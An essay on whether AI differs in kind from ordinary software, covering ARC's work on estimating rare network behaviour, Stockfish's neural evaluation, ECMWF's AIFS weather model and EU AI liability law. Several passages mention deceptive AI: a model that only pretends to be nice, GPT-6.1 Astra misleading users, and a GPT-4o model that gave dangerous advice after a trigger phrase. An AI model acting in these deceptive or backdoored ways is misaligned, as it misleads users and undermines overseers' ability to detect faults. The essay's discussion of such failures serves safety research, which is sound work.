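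All these networks are untrained, with weights like those a developer starts from. Training changes the weights so that related requests get related answers, and the theorem doesn't cover the trained weights. Somebody can also build a cryptographic function into a network by choosing its weights, so you can't tell whether a system's behaviour has usable structure just from knowing that it is a neural network.

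Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of ARC's conjecture for random tanh networks and take no position on whether it is true. The inputs are the 2ⁿ lists of n numbers that are each 1 or −1, and the coincidence is that no input gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The details seem to need adjusting, because this coincidence is too common. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so if the outputs are independent, a random network should have about one such input on average, and roughly 37% of random networks would have none. The verifier V can't accept all of that 37% and still reject 99% of random networks. The coincidence would be rare enough if it concerned only half of the output numbers.

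### Reading a network instead of running it

An explanation is more useful if it helps someone predict what a network will do. In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set out a way to measure this. The baseline is the sampling method Ulam used for solitaire, which here means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works badly for rare events. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion requests, that behavior will almost certainly not appear in 10,000 trials.

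Suppose a monitoring program counts a reply as catastrophic only if it has three particular faults, and each fault occurs once in a million requests. Someone who could tell from the model's structure that the faults are independent could multiply the three rates and get 1 in 10¹⁸. Measuring the rates separately would take roughly three million runs, while waiting for all three faults to occur together would take about 10¹⁸ runs. If one cause could produce all three faults, the product would be far too low, so the estimate depends on understanding the structure correctly.

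According to ARC's matching sampling principle, it should always be possible to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as well as by running samples. For every type of network, there should be an estimating program that works for any weights, provided it gets a suitable explanation of them, which may be about as long as the weights themselves. With N random samples, the expected squared error of the average is the variance of the network's output divided by N, and the program must match or beat that error in about the same time.

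An explanation could meet this standard by simply containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC adds a second input, called the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. An explanation of acceptable length is too short to contain a separate answer for each context.

The program must also be "mechanistic", which ARC does not define formally. Roughly, the program has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untried inputs resemble the ones it has tried. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic program with no explanation for the pattern would include those hundred outputs in its average but still assume that the rest average 0.

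ARC argues that explanations could still compete with sampling, because any difference too large to be chance must have a cause in the structure. In its example, a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 for 49% of inputs, where a rough calculation suggests 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The explanation might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, in which case a program could try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact share. Among so few combinations, chance can easily produce 49% instead of 50%, so the difference needs no further explanation.

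An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a version of the principle in which a second program builds the explanation while the network is training. This program would track every training step and take about as long as the training, roughly doubling the total computation.

### Results in 2026

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that the idea works for some multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks like those described earlier, when their weights are random. Their method works without running any inputs through the network.

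A single ReLU shows how this is possible. If its input follows the standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. In a whole network, the numbers in later layers no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method tracks statistics called cumulants. These include the average of each number, its variance and its correlation with others, and, for more accuracy, measures of how groups of three or more depart from the bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

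On networks with 256 numbers in each layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts it would outperform sampling in wider networks.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. An event that rare has a 99% chance of never appearing in 5,695 samples.

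These results depend on the weights being random. The researchers also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees no longer hold once a network is partly trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary, compares the work to part of the first step of a proof by induction. ARC has a plan for the remaining step, which would extend the method to trained networks, but expects it to be much harder.

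The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, illustrates the difficulty. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 weights. A language model with 100 billion weights has more than 200 million times as many as that network.

*Low probability estimation*, a talk that ARC's Jacob Hilton gave in October 2025, describes results for very small trained language models, with one to four layers. The most accurate method, importance sampling, favours inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity were less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling. So knowledge of a trained model's internals can help, but the best method still had to run the model.

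To improve its approach, ARC is now offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation methods, again for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

### Facts that a network cannot explain

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that the approach will ever work for models that learn from real text. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, not because of anything in its weights, so any explanation of the model has to accept this as a brute fact about the training text. But then an explanation might also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, and that explanation would also fit a model that was only pretending to be nice.

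Matolcsi thinks explaining too much would be just as bad. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A program that looked for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and run out of computing power before it reached anything relevant to safety. He adds that mathematicians have long used informal arguments for statements they can't prove, and that nobody has created a formal language for those arguments. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

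In a 2026 comment on the essay, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had changed its approach. It now accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world and wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of calculation. For example, it hopes to use a chess network's weights to estimate how much losing the queen reduces the network's chances against a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing the games. It would also prefer the facts it accepts about the data to be simple. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up very few of a model's weights, whereas the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself.

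This answers, in outline, Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line. It also commits ARC to explaining far more than before, though ARC has not yet shown that it can do this for small trained networks. The commenter agreed that the new plan was much more ambitious but saw an advantage in that, because clearer claims would let ARC succeed or fail sooner.

Even if ARC succeeds, people may not understand large networks any better. ARC expects its explanations to be as long as the weights in some cases, and possibly just as incomprehensible. Another program would take them as input and return a number, such as the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Developers could then predict one of a model's most important properties without understanding how the model works.

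## Difference in kind or in degree

If ARC succeeds, some people might count a model with a known failure rate as ordinary software, like a Bloom filter. Others might still call it a different kind of thing because nobody wrote it. Both groups could agree on every fact about the model and disagree only about what counts as a difference in kind.

### Three tests

The strictest test is whether AI has a property that no earlier software had. Premise 3 of the continuity argument, that a shared feature cannot set AI apart, is then true by definition. Someone who thinks AI is different has to deny premise 2, that unpredictability is the point of difference, and name a property that is new. This is hard because older programs also used chance, had no known shortcuts to their results, and baffled the people who maintained them. Even the lack of a human designer isn't new, since nobody chose the 1,800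 bits of Adrian Thompson's circuit. A better candidate may be the ability to respond sensibly to almost any request in ordinary language, which no program had thirty years ago. A defender of continuity would have to deny that this ability is new, perhaps by calling it a great improvement on search engines and translation programs.

Under a looser test, a difference in amount counts as a difference in kind if it changes which methods work. At a billion checks a second, a computer can test a network with 40 yes-or-no inputs on every possible case in 18 minutes. With 60 inputs, it would need about 37 years. Each extra input doubles the work, and somewhere between 40 and 60 the method stops being useful. Premise 3 is false under this test, because two systems can share a feature but have such different amounts of it that they need different methods. Someone who thinks AI differs in kind can therefore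 reject premise 3 and accept the other two. A defender of continuity has to show that the methods in question still work, or that they had already failed for older programs. Testing every case had certainly failed by the 1960s. Finding the cause of a fault and rewriting it is better evidence for a difference in kind, since programmers can usually do this with code, but nobody can yet do it reliably with the weights of a large model.

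People can also judge a category by the inferences it supports. Bats fly, turtles have beaks and some dinosaurs had feathers, but someone who knows an animal is a bird can still correctly guess a lot about its bones, eggs and breathing. On this test, a critic of the continuity argument can concede that each of AI's features can be found in some older program, but would still deny premise 2, because the case for a new category rests on how the features occur together and not on unpredictability alone. A defender of continuity has to show that people who think of AI as software predict it at least as well as people who don't.

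None of these tests requires anyone to deny premise 1, that some earlier programs gave outputs their designers could not state in advance.

### Is "software" a useful label?

A few weeks after his first essay, David Manheim adopted the test of inferences in *Technologies and Terminology*. He now accepted that AI is software in some sense, but still thought that calling it software led people to expect the wrong things.

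Titotal had taken the opposite view in the 2024 thread. A neural network may be far harder to understand than other code, but it runs on the same computers and operating systems, and titotal thought calling it "not software" hid these similarities. The commenter who had defended random-looking outputs gave a practical reason for calling AI software. In their experience, people who think of AI as software have better discussions, because everybody knows software can break or be misused. People who stop thinking of it that way often drift into philosophy and neglect fixable problems.

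Later events partly support this. The model that gave 80 different replies about Richard Feynman at temperature zero had an ordinary software problem, which Horace He and colleagues solved by rewriting some routines. Anyone who attributed the variation to the strange nature of AI would have missed that fix. But OpenAI could not find and delete a piece of code that made GPT-6.1 Astra mislead users, although someone who thought of the model as ordinary software would have expected this to be possible.

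Abram Demski, an AI researcher who helped Manheim with the second essay, suggested that AI stands to software as software stands to hardware. A program is only a set of physical states inside a machine, and it does nothing the hardware doesn't do. But Demski thought that a hardware enthusiast who insisted on this would not have predicted the profession of programmer, or how much more complicated machines became once people could program them. Engineers designed the early video game Pong as a circuit, for example, while the makers of later games wrote programs.

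In Manheim's view, a new layer has appeared when the old concepts fail and people need new ones. Circuit designers think about components such as resistors and transistors, while programmers think about variables and algorithms. Loss, scaling laws and emergent misalignment are plausible examples of new concepts for AI, since none of them describes lines of code. Manheim also pointed out that some people who write instructions for language models can't program at all, although many AI systems depend on their work.

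One of the people Manheim was answering, who posts as gjm, had compared AI to a monstrous spreadsheet. Nobody debugs such a spreadsheet in the usual way, and gjm thought AI was similarly odd software, "but more so". Manheim replied that people can debug even a horrendous spreadsheet with the concepts they already have. Another commenter thought the difference might be temporary, because early electronics were also unreliable and hard to debug until engineers learned to build them from dependable parts in separate layers. Manheim doubted that the same would happen with networks trained by gradient descent, because many of their problems seem fundamental.

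A further comment suggests that Demski's comparison may understate the change. Most earlier technology automated processes that people understood reasonably well, such as arithmetic in a calculator. Deep learning automates generalising from many examples, which people do without understanding well how they do it. If so, the step from software to AI is larger than the step from hardware to software, because early programmers at least knew what they were programming the hardware to do.

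Gjm also suggested that an AI system is software in roughly the way a person is chemistry. Chemical processes keep a person alive, and a drug can sometimes correct a fault in them, but chemistry seldom explains why somebody changed jobs. Similarly, code seldom explains why a model gave a particular answer, although rewriting the code can sometimes fix a fault, as it did with the replies about Feynman.

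Low-level descriptions are a poor guide to ordinary programs too. For example, nobody explains a wrong payroll total by the voltages in the processor. But a payroll program comes with a higher-level explanation in the names and comments its programmers wrote, while researchers have to discover one for a language model, as biologists and psychologists do for people.

### Code, data and things that grow

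Some people keep the old categories by classing the program as software and the weights as data. On this view, the weights are like a photograph, and the program is like the software that displays it. Demski objected that weights are active in a way that photographs are not, because people run the weights on other data.

Whether a number counts as code or data can also depend on where a programmer stores it. In the network with a single weight, the programmer could write "multiply x by w" and keep the value 3 in a separate file, or just write "multiply x by 3". Both programs return the same output for every input. Writing all the weights of a language model into its code in this way would make the model no easier to predict or repair. Compilers also blur the distinction, because the data they process is code. So classifying the weights as code or data doesn't establish whether AI is ordinary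 software or whether anybody understands the weights.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". They argue that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, but not how the finished weights produce its behaviour. They compare the weights to DNA, which biologists can read in full without being able to tell what a person will be like.

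Describing a model as grown rather than crafted helps set expectations. People who think of a model this way will test it before trusting it and won't be surprised if a repair has side effects. The description is less convincing as a claim that AI has a property no earlier software had, because Thompson's circuit was grown too. A program can also be partly grown and partly crafted, and its developers can change the proportions over the years.

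### Stockfish before and after its neural network

The free chess program Stockfish has changed in this way. Like Deep Blue, it searches ahead and gives each position it reaches a score, called an evaluation. Titotal used it as an example in the 2024 thread, where it seemed odd to him to call Stockfish software and the neural-network program AlphaZero something else, when both simply return good chess moves.

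Another commenter pointed out that the example was out of date. Stockfish's developers had added a neural network in August 2020 and released it in version 12 the following month. They removed the old hand-written evaluation from the development version on 11 July 2023, according to Soszynski's *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. In between, the program contained both, and users could turn the network on or off with an option called "Use NNUE". If a trained network makes a program different in kind, then changing that setting changed what kind of program Stockfish was.

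The two evaluations have different specifications. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the old one as a function of chess concepts that experts had written by hand. The developers trained the network to match scores for millions of positions, which they got by searching a moderate number of moves ahead. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another chess program, Leela. They didn't specify what makes a position good. But the old evaluation wasn't entirely handmade, because the developers had tuned it by having versions of the program play each other. Users still want the same thing from the program, which is to win games within the rules.

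The method of checking has stayed the same too. The developers play a new version against an old one many thousands of times and measure the difference in Elo points. If one side is d points stronger, its expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In one of its first tests, the network won 24,193 games against the old evaluation, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. It scored 63% of the points, a lead of about 93 Elo with a margin of error of about 2. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, the lead later grew to about 250 Elo, equivalent to 81% of the points.

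By 2023 the old evaluation was about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and the program used it only for nearly decided positions, where its speed made up for its inaccuracy. The developers tested Stockfish without it in three matches of 100,000 games each. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports a loss of about 2 Elo, so the shortened program scored about 49.7% against the full one. The developers decided that the code was no longer worth maintaining.

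Explaining a score became harder. The Chess Programming Wiki describes an online guide that let people enter a position and see how each part of the hand-written evaluation contributed to the total. A programmer who disagreed with one part could rewrite it. The numbers inside the network have no such names. Release 16.1 had added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, but it played some of them badly, and the developers retired it for version 19. Repairing the old evaluation was also partly trial and error, because a programmer who rewrote one part still had to run thousands of games to learn whether the program had become stronger.

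Stockfish's scores now have a clearer meaning. A score of 1.0 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. According to Stockfish's FAQ, it now means a 50% chance of winning, which anyone can check against game results. Training made the evaluation more opaque without making the program's errors harder to measure, largely because every chess game has a definite result.

### Weather models with and without equations

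Weather forecasters now have a similar pair of programs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model called the IFS and a trained one called the AIFS, which it put into regular use on 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). The AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy for each forecast, though its grid points are 28 km apart, compared with 9 km for the IFS.

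Programmers wrote the laws of physics into the IFS, whereas the AIFS learned from decades of past weather. The AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses its own predictions to forecast further ahead. Training reduces the average squared error of its predictions, but this does not rule out physically impossible weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version often forecast negative rainfall, and sometimes forecast more rain from convection, the rising of warm air that causes showers, than total rain.

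Moldovan and colleagues added a last layer to the network that enforces limits during training, though forecasters could have changed the negative numbers to zero afterwards. The layer replaces negative rainfall with zero. For convective rain, it limits a number from the network to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the total rainfall. If the total is 10 mm, a network output of 1.3 gives a forecast of 10 mm of convective rain, and an output of −0.2 gives a forecast of none. The revised model took about three days to train and also made fewer false forecasts of light rain.

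The developers can now promise that no forecast will contain negative rain, whatever the weights are, much as quicksort's designer can promise a sorted list. Neither they nor the designers of the IFS can promise that the amount of rain will be right.

The forecasters check both models against the weather that follows, and are sometimes puzzled by errors in the IFS, which they wrote themselves. On 30 April 2025 the IFS forecast temperatures that were too low during a heatwave in France, even a day ahead. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that a version of the AIFS that produces many forecasts at once came closer, and ECMWF was still investigating why the IFS had failed. Both models had underestimated the heaviest rain in a storm in the Alps two weeks earlier, the AIFS by more.

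A model can also score well and still have faults. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report improving how the model represents rising and sinking air in the tropics, which had been too strong high in the atmosphere. The change made the model more realistic but didn't directly improve its scores, so someone looking only at the scores would not have known that anything was wrong.

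An upgrade in May 2026 shows how the forecasters repair each model. The IFS had been forecasting too much heavy rain that stayed in one place, so its scientists revised the convection and cloud code to make rain move more realistically from sea to land. ECMWF (2026) listed this as one of the main changes. In a presentation, ECMWF reported that the convection changes improved temperature forecasts low in the atmosphere but made humidity forecasts worse higher up. The scientists found these side effects by testing, but they could trace them to a particular change.

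The same upgrade made the AIFS's forecasts worse, although nobody had changed the AIFS itself. Both models start from an estimate of the current weather that combines observations with a short IFS forecast. When the IFS changed, this estimate no longer matched the AIFS's training data, and the AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%.

Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, tried two repairs with five months of data from the new IFS. When they finished training on the new data alone, the model either fitted those five months too closely or failed to learn from them properly, depending on the learning rate. Mixing the new data with older data worked better. In the Arctic, however, the repaired model's temperature errors were still up to 30% larger than the previous version's had been before the upgrade, with each version measured against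 the IFS's own estimate of the weather. The researchers think the model hasn't fully learned how snow on sea ice affects the air above. They could explain the fault quite well, but they had no line of code to correct and expect to need more data.

Both models also estimate their own errors from the spread of about fifty forecasts with slightly different starting states. The AIFS adds random noise inside the network as well, with a different seed for each forecast. If the spread is right, the standard deviation among the forecasts should equal the typical error of their average. The AIFS's spread is too wide for many quantities, as if the standard deviation were 2 degrees when the typical error was 1.5. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because the AIFS uses starting variations designed for the IFS, whose larger errors require a wider spread. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*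 publicly lists this and other faults, such as traces of rain in deserts, and describes most of them as still under investigation.

Forecasters have been able to use a trained model responsibly despite its opacity because they can check it against daily weather measurements, compare it with an independent model, and build physical limits into the network. Chatbot developers have no comparable measurements for checking whether most replies were good.

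### How the law draws the line

European lawmakers have classified AI in a practical way, putting it in different categories in different laws. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1893, when it ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duty, although botanists count them as fruit.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on some makers and users of AI, so it has to distinguish AI from other software. *Recital 12*, which explains the Act's definition, separates AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and excludes systems based on "the rules defined solely by natural persons". It describes a "capability to infer" as a key characteristic of AI, which includes working out how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition doesn't require a system to be unpredictable or trained. Systems that infer from knowledge encoded by people also count,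 so a program like MYCIN might qualify even though its makers wrote all of its rules.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give examples meant to clarify this. A chess program that searches with a hand-written evaluation falls outside the definition, which would exclude Stockfish before version 12. A physics-based weather model that uses machine learning only to speed up some calculations also falls outside, but early medical expert systems fall inside. Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticizes the examples for having no obvious underlying logic, and the guidelines for magnifying the contradictions in the recital about rules written by people.

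The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) serves a different purpose, compensating people harmed by defective products whether or not the maker was careless. Lawmakers did not need to separate AI from other software for this purpose. They count all software as a product and list AI systems as an example, alongside operating systems and applications. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the previous rules, from 1985, still cover older ones.

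Lawmakers also did not rely on a simple distinction between code and data. Under the directive, a file that controls a 3D printer is a product, because an error in it can produce a dangerous object, but the contents of an e-book are not.

Under the European Union's directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should still be liable when that behaviour harms someone. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, the person only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise. The directive gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain what makes a particular AI system hard to understand.

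Some politicians think AI needs liability rules of its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back.

Companies have a defence if they can prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, either when the product went on the market or while they still controlled it. A company that can still update a product counts as controlling it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that anyone could have consulted, so a company's own ignorance is no defence. EU countries may keep existing laws that remove this defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also remove it for specific types of product where the public interest justifies this.

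Courts will have to decide how the defence applies to a language model. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only when a request contains a certain phrase, like the GPT-4o model that misbehaved after its trigger. Anyone who typed the phrase could discover the defect in seconds, but no known method would have reliably found the phrase beforehand. A similar question could arise about a hand-written program like the Therac-25's, whose fault appeared only after unusually quick typing.
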